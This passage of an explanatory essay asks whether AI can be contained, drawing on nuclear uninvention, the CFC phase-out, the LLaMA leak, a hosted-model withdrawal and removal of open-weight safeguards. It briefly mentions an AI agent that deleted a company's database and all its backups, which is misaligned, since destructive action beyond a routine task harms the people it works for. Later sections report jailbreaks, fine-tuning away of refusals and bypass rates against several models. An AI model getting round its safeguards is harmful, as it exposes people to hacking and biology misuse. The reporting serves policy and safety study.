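# Can AI be put back in the bottle? Irreversibility, diffusion and the limits of restraint

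## What the genie metaphor says and where it comes from

"The genie is out of the bottle" is an English idiom for something that nobody can undo, such as a leaked secret or a force already in motion. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it stands for the argument that this powerful technology now exists and nobody can call it back, so trying to stop it, slow it or keep it in a few hands is wasted effort. People use the phrase when a government proposes rules for AI or when researchers warn of its dangers. It combines several separate claims about knowledge, usefulness, copying and competition.

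### The fisherman and the jinni

The image of the genie in the bottle comes from "The Fisherman and the Jinni", a story in the *One Thousand and One Nights*, an Arabic collection of mostly Middle Eastern and Indian tales. The student introduction *The Thousand and One Nights* dates the earliest known fragment to 879 and the first European translation, Antoine Galland's into French, to 1704.

In Edward Lane's nineteenth-century English version, which Hivemind's *The Story of the Fisherman* reprints, a poor old man casts his net only four times a day. One day the first three casts bring up a dead ass, a jar of mud and some broken pots, and the fourth brings up a brass bottle with a lead stopper bearing Solomon's seal. He picks out the lead with a knife, meaning to sell the bottle, and smoke pours out and thickens into a jinni whose head reaches the clouds. Eighteen centuries earlier, Solomon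 had shut the jinni in the bottle for rebellion and had his servants throw it into the sea. For the first hundred years the jinni vowed to enrich whoever freed him. For the next hundred he promised the treasures of the earth, and for four hundred more he promised three wishes. Then he lost his temper and swore to kill his liberator, letting him choose only how he would die.

The fisherman says he cannot believe that such a large creature ever fitted into the bottle. To prove that he did, the jinni turns back into smoke and goes in, and the fisherman forces the stopper back into place. So in the tale behind the saying, the genie does go back in the bottle, but he does not stay there. The jinni pleads and swears to help, and the fisherman lets him out a second time. The jinni keeps his word and leads him to a pond of strange fish that make his family's fortune. The recapture worked because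 there was only one jinni, the fisherman still had the stopper, and the jinni was vain enough to cooperate.

### From the bomb to the chatbot

The idiom is much younger than the story. Grammarist's *The genie is out of the bottle* says it became popular in the 1960s and suggests, without offering proof, a link to the nuclear bomb. By then, Americans had already seen atomic energy portrayed as a genie. Broinowski's *The perfect genie* describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission set out after the war to replace the image of the "bad atom" with a good one. It also describes how films such as *A is for Atom* (1953) and Disney's *Our Friend the Atom* (1957), which animated the fisherman's story, showed calm scientists directing a genie who could serve as warrior, engineer, farmer or healer. The films presented the genie as obedient and its release as welcome.

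Many of the people who had built the bomb were less cheerful, but they still thought something could be done. On 30 August 1945 they founded a body to promote the use of scientific advances "in the best interests of humanity", according to SNAC's archive record *Association of Los Alamos Scientists*. Futility Closet's *The Atomic Genie* puts the number of founders at about 500. That November some of them joined colleagues from elsewhere in the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, in a wider federation that campaigned for international control of atomic energy. According to FAS's *Our History*, the federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948 and had been instrumental in passing the law that kept the American arsenal under civilian control. These scientists took it for granted that the knowledge existed and argued over who should control its use.

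Later the genie became a stock reply to nuclear disarmers, meaning that nobody can get rid of the bomb because nobody can disinvent it. History News Network's *Can the Nuclear Genie Be Put Back In the Bottle?* answers by separating knowledge from technology. Published ideas rarely go away, because libraries and textbooks preserve them, but a device lasts only as long as people keep making and using it. The article's best example is the hand mortar, a seventeenth-century gun that fired a grenade with a burning fuse. The fuse could set off the grenade in the barrel, and a wrong measure of powder could drop it among the gunner's own troops. Soldiers gave the weapon up, although anyone could have kept building it. This answer has a gap, because many of the article's other examples, such as stone axes and bows, were replaced by something that did the same job better. Nuclear weapons have no such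 successor, and disarmers and their opponents already disagree about whether they are as useless as the article holds.

The same exchange has since taken place over AI. In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Burland (2023) wrote in *Navigating the Impact of Generative AI* that there was no putting the genie back. He argued that AI models, unlike nuclear material or enrichment plants, can be built anywhere without anyone noticing, so regulation would be largely ceremonial in the short term. Katten's *The AI Genie Is Not Going Back in the Bottle*, a law firm's response to the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, argues that competition forces businesses to adopt AI or be crushed, and asks of scientists holding back, "who goes first?" Even so, it looks to regulation to achieve what restraint cannot. Upadhyaya (2026), in *AI*,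 a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, but that policymakers can still steer it.

The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) disputes the saying, arguing that societies have often put a technological genie back in the bottle. His long list of examples includes London's battery-powered taxis of 1897, human cloning, thalidomide, asbestos, leaded petrol and Concorde. The list is useful, but it mixes different kinds of case. The taxis failed within two years because they were slow, costly and unreliable, but electric cabs returned to London in 2019, so this was a long delay. Leaded petrol disappeared because governments phased it out. On human cloning, the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005, with 84 states in favour. Morrison also expected AI to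 go the way of the taxis because language models had stopped improving and investors would lose patience. Since he wrote that in August 2025, models have kept improving and investors have not lost patience. His historical point, that technologies do sometimes stop, does not depend on that forecast.

Other writers draw different lessons from the genie, so the metaphor alone evidently does not determine which policy to adopt. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) focus on the danger that genies grant wishes exactly as worded. One of their examples is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) that ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all its backups. They also object that sellers have presented every wave of automation as inevitable. *When the genie gets out*, Campbell's column for a North Carolina audience, treats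 the genie's escape as a reason for politicians to act.

### How an analogy steers policy

*AI is Like…*, Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, describes how metaphors influence a technology at five stages of its history. They affect which inventions attract engineers and money, which disciplines study the effects, which issues reach the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts apply existing law to the technology. For example, if a judge likens a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of the American legal protection for online services that carry other people's words, but if the judge sees the chatbot as a producer of content, the maker may be liable for its output.

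The size of the effect is harder to establish. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Most people in both groups still favored law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

The review collects 55 analogies for AI, but the genie is not among them. The closest are the "demon" or "god-like AI", which suggests a force beyond human understanding or control, and the nuclear weapon, which directs attention to races between states and to proliferation. The genie metaphor combines elements of both. Maas singles out how framings affect whether people think regulation is feasible at all. A policymaker who accepts that the bottle is open has little reason to ask how many copies of a system exist, who holds them or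 what it costs to make another. Maas recommends asking which features a metaphor emphasizes and which it hides, and does not conclude that people should give up analogies or that any one of them is correct.

### Models, weights and copies

Applying the metaphor to AI requires knowing what can be released. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often many billions of them. These numbers are set during training, when a computer gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the true word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The resulting numbers, called weights, make up the finished model. Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable machines can run the model.

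Those machines supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering a single question takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

A developer can offer a finished model in two ways. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. A hosted model runs only on computers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet and receive answers without getting the weights. News reports call both a "release", but only an open-weight release gives other people copies of the model.

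Invention, diffusion and adoption are separate processes. Invention is the first time anyone makes a technology work. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors. Adoption is its use in practice by people and firms, which can come much later than diffusion. A hospital may have access to a model for years before its doctors change how they work. In AI, one measure of diffusion is the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a model that anyone can download.

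Policies aimed at these processes also differ. Restraint is a decision not to develop, release or use a technology that one could have, whether temporarily or permanently. Containment limits an existing technology to a few holders or to set uses, as the atomic scientists wanted for nuclear energy. A delay is an outcome in which a capability arrives or spreads later, and it can result from restraint, containment or commercial failure, as with the London taxis. If a company decides not to publish its model's weights and a rival publishes an equally capable model a year later, the company's restraint has delayed the spread of that capability by a year.

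### Five premises and a conclusion

With these terms the saying comes apart into five premises, each about a different thing.

| Premise | What it concerns | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge cannot be unlearned | Ideas and skills | The skill lapses because nobody practises it |
| A useful technology will not be given up | Demand | Users or governments reject it over cost or danger, or something better replaces it |
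| Copies cannot be recalled | Files | Every copy sits on machines that one party controls |
| Others will reach the capability anyway | Rivals' ability | Rivals lack something scarce, such as compute |
| No competitor will hold back | Rivals' will | Rivals agree to stop, or each has its own reasons to |

The conclusion is that restraint is pointless. People who use the saying seldom state all five premises, and they rely on different ones. Burland relies on the ability of others to build models undetected, and Katten's post on the pressure of competition.

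Any of the premises can hold while another fails. Anyone interested can still find out how to build a hand mortar, but no army uses one. Conversely, states and companies still want large rockets, but according to Morrison, NASA no longer has the tooling and manufacturing capability that produced the engines of its Moon rocket in the 1960s.

For AI, the premise about copies is strongest when a model's weights are open, because strangers have the file, and it fails when the model is hosted, because the developer can switch it off. Switching it off does not stop a rival from training an equally capable one, so the premise about others may still be true. Conversely, a million people may have a permanent copy of last year's model while only a handful of companies have the compute to build the next one.

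Being able to build frontier AI is also different from wanting to. One company may be desperate to reach the frontier but lack the chips, while another may have the chips but prefer not to race if it could trust the others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes the leading AI companies are in the second position. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks each of their chief executives wants to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. If he is right, the premise about competitors is true of each company acting alone but may be false of all of them acting together under rules that bind everyone.

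Even if all five premises are true, they do not prove that restraint is pointless. They show that a technology will not vanish and will eventually spread. The conclusion also requires the assumption that a later arrival, fewer holders or narrower uses would bring no benefit. Upadhyaya accepts that the incentives behind AI are too strong for it to be stopped, but refuses to make that assumption.

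## Whether a technology can be forgotten or given up

People who say that knowledge cannot be unlearned usually mean what sociologists of science call explicit knowledge, which is information or instructions that somebody can put into words or symbols, store, and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it from one another through practice and example. The usual illustration is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but few could explain.

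A skill lasts only while people practise it and train successors, so it can die out even if every book on the subject survives.

### The case for uninventing the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this distinction to the bomb. They argued that designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit skill as well as physics. If all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die without successors. Diagrams and instructions would remain, but later engineers could not just copy them. They would have to relearn the craft by trial and error, which might be as hard as it was the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a qualified sense, because somebody could always redevelop them, though slowly and at great cost.

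The argument depends on how much of the work relies on tacit knowledge. The article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that building the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because shaping the metals, casting the explosives and firing the detonators simultaneously proved far harder than the physicists had expected.

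MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer simulations of up to a million lines of code, but they insisted that these were approximations and that knowing when to trust them took judgement. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the bomb's actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. A newcomer with the right physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the work. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up.

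Many of these witnesses had an interest in the matter, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need for judgement formed by testing was one of their arguments. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limitation is that most of the witnesses had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, which leave little room for error, and a cruder bomb might need less judgement.

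For that reason, the record of later programmes matters more. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at how well each programme could build on others' earlier work.

| Programme | What it had to work from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A diagram and detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | First test after four years, slightly longer than the original American project |
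| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory | First test after five years, with a design that departed from the original |
| Livermore, the second American laboratory | Los Alamos's documents and data | Its first two tests, in 1953, failed |
| Pakistan | A proven Chinese design, according to American officials | Several years to master the design |
| Iraq | Published research, computer programs and a great deal of imported equipment | No weapon by 1991, after about fifteen years |

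The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Every country in it also had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, and that takes years whatever the designers know. Livermore could draw on the American stock, but its designers deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. Israel also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. The first tests abroad all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong version of their thesis. The Pakistani case is the most telling because the reported delay concerned the bomb mechanism itself. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook does not mean the first cake will succeed, but the account of the delay rests on the word of officials.

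The sociologists list further reasons for caution. Knowing that the bomb is possible would by itself encourage anyone trying to rebuild it. Engineers could bring relevant skills from work on nuclear power stations and conventional explosives. A group content with a crude device might also skip much of what the large programmes did. Mackenzie and Spinardi say in a newspaper summary of the work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent, though American intelligence knew of its small, secret programme and monitored it in reasonable detail.

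*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably still go ahead, but will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Uninvention in this sense therefore gives other governments time to find out about the programme and decide what to do while its engineers are still learning.

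The nuclear states treat weapon design as a skill that can be lost. After the United States stopped testing in the early 1990s, fewer and fewer of its designers had ever taken a weapon from concept to test. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on an archive meant to preserve their knowledge, and Gusterson (2005) described laboratories trying to train a new generation on simulated tests. According to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the head of the agency responsible for the arsenal said that everyone still at the laboratories who had brought a weapon from concept to fielding would fit in one bus. The loss of experienced designers has not disarmed any of these states.

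### Three physicists and a library

An earlier experiment at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, seems to support the opposite conclusion from the sociologists'. Livermore wanted to know which country might be the "nth" to get the bomb, and whether a small state could design one from public information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it employed three physicists from May 1964 to April 1967. D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden had new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics.

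Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the students began in the university library, which had plenty of material from the American programme to spread civilian nuclear power. They had no access to secret material. When they wanted to run a test, they gave a written description to an intermediary, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. They also used a punch-card computer and set off a few controlled explosions. After three years of part-time work, they handed in a design for an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. A weapons designer later told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

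The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, obtained a heavily censored version of the summary report in 1995. The report concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The bibliography is still secret, which suggests that officials took this result seriously.

The usual reply is that the three men produced only a design. They never had to cast plutonium or make explosive charges without cracks and bubbles, the kind of work that had taken up most of the staff at Los Alamos. The anonymous designers who answered their questions also drew on two decades of American testing, which no small country would have. Nobody built the device, so the verdict on it was an expert's estimate.

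The experiment does show that keeping the basic design secret would not be enough. Dobson thought the team's great advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say this knowledge would survive disarmament. Learning from published sources is the easiest part of making a bomb, while the practical skills take years to acquire and the fissile material takes an industry to produce. Nautilus concludes that access to this material is what holds countries back, and this is where the international non-proliferation system concentrates its controls. Only six more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the experiment began, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up.

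### Abandoning what everybody remembers

Soldiers gave up the hand mortar without forgetting how to make it, and people have abandoned grander ideas too. According to an article in Common Dreams, the physicist Edward Teller wanted to use hydrogen bombs to dig seaports in the Arctic, and Freeman Dyson and others spent years on a rocket designed to be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The article argues that people do not have to force bad technology out of existence, because they ignore it once it stops being useful.

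This explains why abandonment is more common than suppression. Suppressing a technology requires watching everyone who might want it for as long as they want it, whereas most complicated technologies need constant funding, and their users can abandon them just by ceasing to pay. Dennis, for example, calls nuclear weapons fragile objects that need a support system costing millions or billions of dollars a year just to stay in existence. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) bases its account of disarmament on this point and treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings that a state can unravel.

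Teller's harbours were easy to give up, however, because nobody depended on them. The premise that people will not give up a useful technology applies to technologies with satisfied users. Usefulness has to be assessed user by user, because a weapon that is useless to a country's citizens may be very useful to its generals or to the firms that maintain it.

### Why early choices harden

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change or stop it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is part of so many businesses and habits that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma does not imply that late control is impossible.

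MacKenzie describes one reason why technologies become harder to give up, which he credits to the economist Brian Arthur and the historian Paul David. Many technologies show increasing returns to adoption: they improve as more people use them, because they gain more experience and research. A telephone is also worth more when more people have one. An early lead can therefore become overwhelming, even if the leading technology was no better to begin with.

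In Arthur's 1989 model of the process, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Some customers prefer A and others prefer B. Suppose a customer gets 10 points from the preferred technology and 7 from the other, plus 1 point for every earlier customer who chose the same one. Each customer chooses whichever technology scores higher when they arrive. The table shows the choice facing a customer who prefers B.

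| Earlier users of A | Earlier users of B | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | B |
| 6 | 3 | 13 | 13 | Either |
| 7 | 3 | 14 | 13 | A |
| 107 | 3 | 114 | 13 | A |

Once A is four users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and so does everybody after them. The lead changes at random until one technology is that far ahead, so B would have won if a chance run of early customers had preferred it instead. The subsidy needed to reverse the choice also grows quickly. At the start, just over 3 points would persuade a customer to take the technology they like less. After 110 customers, even somebody who prefers B would need more than 101 points to choose it.

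There are two ways out of the trap. If the benefit added by earlier users stops growing at, say, 2 points, it never outweighs a 3-point preference, and both technologies survive. The other is for users to switch together. A customer who gives up A on their own loses the benefit of 107 fellow users, but if they all switch at once, they keep that benefit. A treaty or a law with a fixed date can coordinate such a switch.

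### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were deeply entrenched by the time their harm became clear, as Collingridge would have predicted. Chemists developed them around 1930 as a coolant that neither burned nor poisoned people, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in earlier refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would break down the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, when the industry was half a century old, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

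The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries followed by 2010. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund paid for poorer members to convert their factories. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

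Substitutes made this possible, but most of them still had to be developed. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when it became more likely. Once the first, modest limits were in place, manufacturers knew there would be a market for replacements, and as the replacements arrived, governments found it easier to agree on stricter limits. Refrigerator owners hardly noticed the change, because the new chemicals kept food just as cold.

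Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. People also still knew how to make CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. The phase-out held because instruments far away could detect the gas in the air, and because few buyers still had a reason to want it.

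### What could lapse in AI

A model's weights, the code that runs it and the papers that describe it are explicit knowledge that a computer can copy without error. Weights are also harder to uninvent than a bomb design because they are the working product rather than instructions for making it, and running them takes only ordinary computing skill. Nor do they decay. A Los Alamos scientist asked the Los Angeles Times whether anyone could park a jumbo jet for two or three decades and be certain that it would start. An old model file, by contrast, will run if the disk is sound and somebody keeps suitable software and machines.

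Training a new frontier model, by contrast, takes skill that is partly tacit. Some of this skill is visible in a logbook that Meta researchers published in 2022 with their language model OPT-175B. Over about two months, hardware failures alone forced them to restart the training by hand at least 35 times. When the training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved state and made smaller adjustments to the weights. Staff have to recognise such trouble early and guess which remedy will work, much as weapons designers had to know when to distrust a simulation. Full-scale training runs are also so expensive that few people ever take part in one.

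MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore applies far better to models not yet built than to those that already exist. If all the leading companies stopped training for a generation, their successors would probably have to relearn much of the work. No such pause has happened, and engineers who change employers take their skills with them. The sociologists' cautions apply too, because everybody knows that such models are possible and people in neighbouring fields have many of the skills. The need for tacit knowledge also tends to shrink. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only for a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now built into a machine. Published training code and logbooks similarly reduce the need for tacit knowledge in AI.

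AI could also make other crafts less dependent on tacit knowledge. If a chatbot could coach a beginner through delicate manual work, the need for practical skill would no longer slow the spread of dangerous techniques in biology or elsewhere. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being told which materials to use or how the equipment worked.

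The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it may have given none.

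The participants' accounts fit the idea of tacit skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show what the hands should do. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners may have been unable to spot the errors. However, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which fits the idea less well. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some skills that seem tacit may be hard to learn without a teacher only because nobody has filmed them.

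The trial is limited as evidence about the danger. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so the results are weak evidence of whether a beginner could carry out a whole project alone. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. The models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

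Even if the skill of training models never lapses, people could still decide to stop using some of them. The forces Arthur described are already at work here, as companies build software around models and train their staff to rely on them. Belief adds to the effect. MacKenzie observes that confidence in a technology's success attracts the engineers, investors and customers who make it succeed. His example is Moore's Law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip will keep doubling, which became a target for the industry. The saying about the genie could also become self-fulfilling if investors and officials act on it, though MacKenzie adds that many confident predictions about technology have failed.

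The CFC case suggests that users will give up a particular kind of AI more readily than AI as a whole. Most users want a translated letter or a working program and do not care which model produces it. If a government withdrew one dangerous type of model, they could switch to a safer one that did nearly the same work, and developers would have a reason to build it, as DuPont had with its replacement coolants. If it withdrew every model, users would have to go back to working without AI, which many would resist. Enforcement would also be harder than with CFCs, because air measurements can reveal CFC emissions but not a model running on a private computer.

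## Why published model weights cannot be recalled

A developer publishes a model by uploading its weights to a public website, most often Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models. People can then copy the files and run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

The developer of a hosted model can respond to misuse by monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating odd activity, shutting out a user, updating the safeguards or withdrawing the model altogether. Toh and Jain (2026) give this list in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* to argue against publishing frontier weights, but people who favour publication can accept it too. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, leaves open whether to publish them, but also puts the dividing line at the moment when the public can download the file.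 The table shows what usually happens to the file next, though the order varies.

| Step | What happens | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A user copies the weights to their own machine | Monitoring, rate limits and the power to shut the user out |
| Mirroring | Other people put copies on other sites or share them directly | Withdrawal, because deleting the original leaves the other copies |
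| Compression | Someone rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper machines | Control over the hardware people need, and the means of finding copies by looking for identical files |
| Further training | Someone adjusts the weights with new examples | The safeguards trained into the model |
| Redistribution | Someone uploads the altered model under a new name | Knowledge of which systems descend from the original |

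Developers can publish a corrected version of a model, but they cannot make anyone install it, and people who prefer the old behaviour will keep the old file. Mindgard, an AI security company, spent a week getting past the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reported the problem to Moonshot but had heard nothing back, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Even a quick fix would have protected only Moonshot's own service and later downloads.

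Safety tests also lose much of their value once a model's weights are published, because each test covers only one version of the model. Toh and Jain point out that a model may pass a test that modified versions, made later by other people, would fail, and nobody has to test those versions before using them.

### The LLaMA leak

An early case is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use, and did not intend to publish them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and some complied, but the files kept circulating.

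Outsiders soon began to adapt the model. The smallest version had about 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run it on a laptop with the weights rounded to 4 bits, which reduces them to about 3.5 gigabytes. That same month, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. Generating the examples and training the model cost less than $600 in total. The researchers took down their public demonstration within days, partly because the model made things up, but their data and training code stayed online, so others could repeat the work.

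The licence did not allow recipients to pass the weights on, so Meta had the law on its side. This made little practical difference, because Meta had given the file to many people and any one of them could leak it. The leak is evidence that recall fails, but it does not show that the release did great harm, since LLaMA was weak by today's standards and nobody has tied a catastrophe to it. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

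### Switching off a hosted model

Events in June 2026 showed how hosted models differ from published weights. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, identifies the sender as the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

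According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that much weaker models could do the same and that the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry.

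Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick evidently thought there were risks. In a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that the company had worked with the government to "address risks associated with the Covered Models".

The government let a set of American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers regained Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the time from the withdrawal to the lifting of the controls at 18 days. In that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. It runs on computers that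 Anthropic controls, so users could not decline it.

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the directive, according to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the model (Sivesind, 2026, in *Alert*). If, a week later, a government had ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2, the company could have closed its own service and deleted the original files, but downloaded copies would have kept working and their holders would have had a licence to use them.

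Withdrawing a hosted model also has limits. Anthropic could not retrieve the answers and code that Fable 5 had produced in its first three days. Anthropic's control over the model also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Withdrawing a model from everyone cuts off people who have done nothing wrong, which is one reason some users prefer a model that nobody can take away.

### Safeguards that users can remove

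Most developers of open-weight models train them to refuse at least some dangerous requests. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away with little money or expertise. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions altered in this way. The number of distinct models is probably much smaller, because such listings include compressed copies and repeated uploads.

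GLM-5.2 had few refusals to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested it on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both fields, although it must have based its estimate of Opus 4.7's hacking ability on something other than a completed test.

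CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and called its safeguards "mixed". The model helped develop exploits, which agrees with SaferAI's result, but refused some other kinds of request. Such refusals matter mostly for casual users. Even if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse every dangerous request, a determined user would have needed only one more step to misuse it.

Hosted models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web also reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block each jailbreak for all users once they know about it.

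The last chance to strengthen an open-weight model's safeguards comes before publication. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The work seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) got past the published model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs independent confirmation.

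### Building protection into the weights

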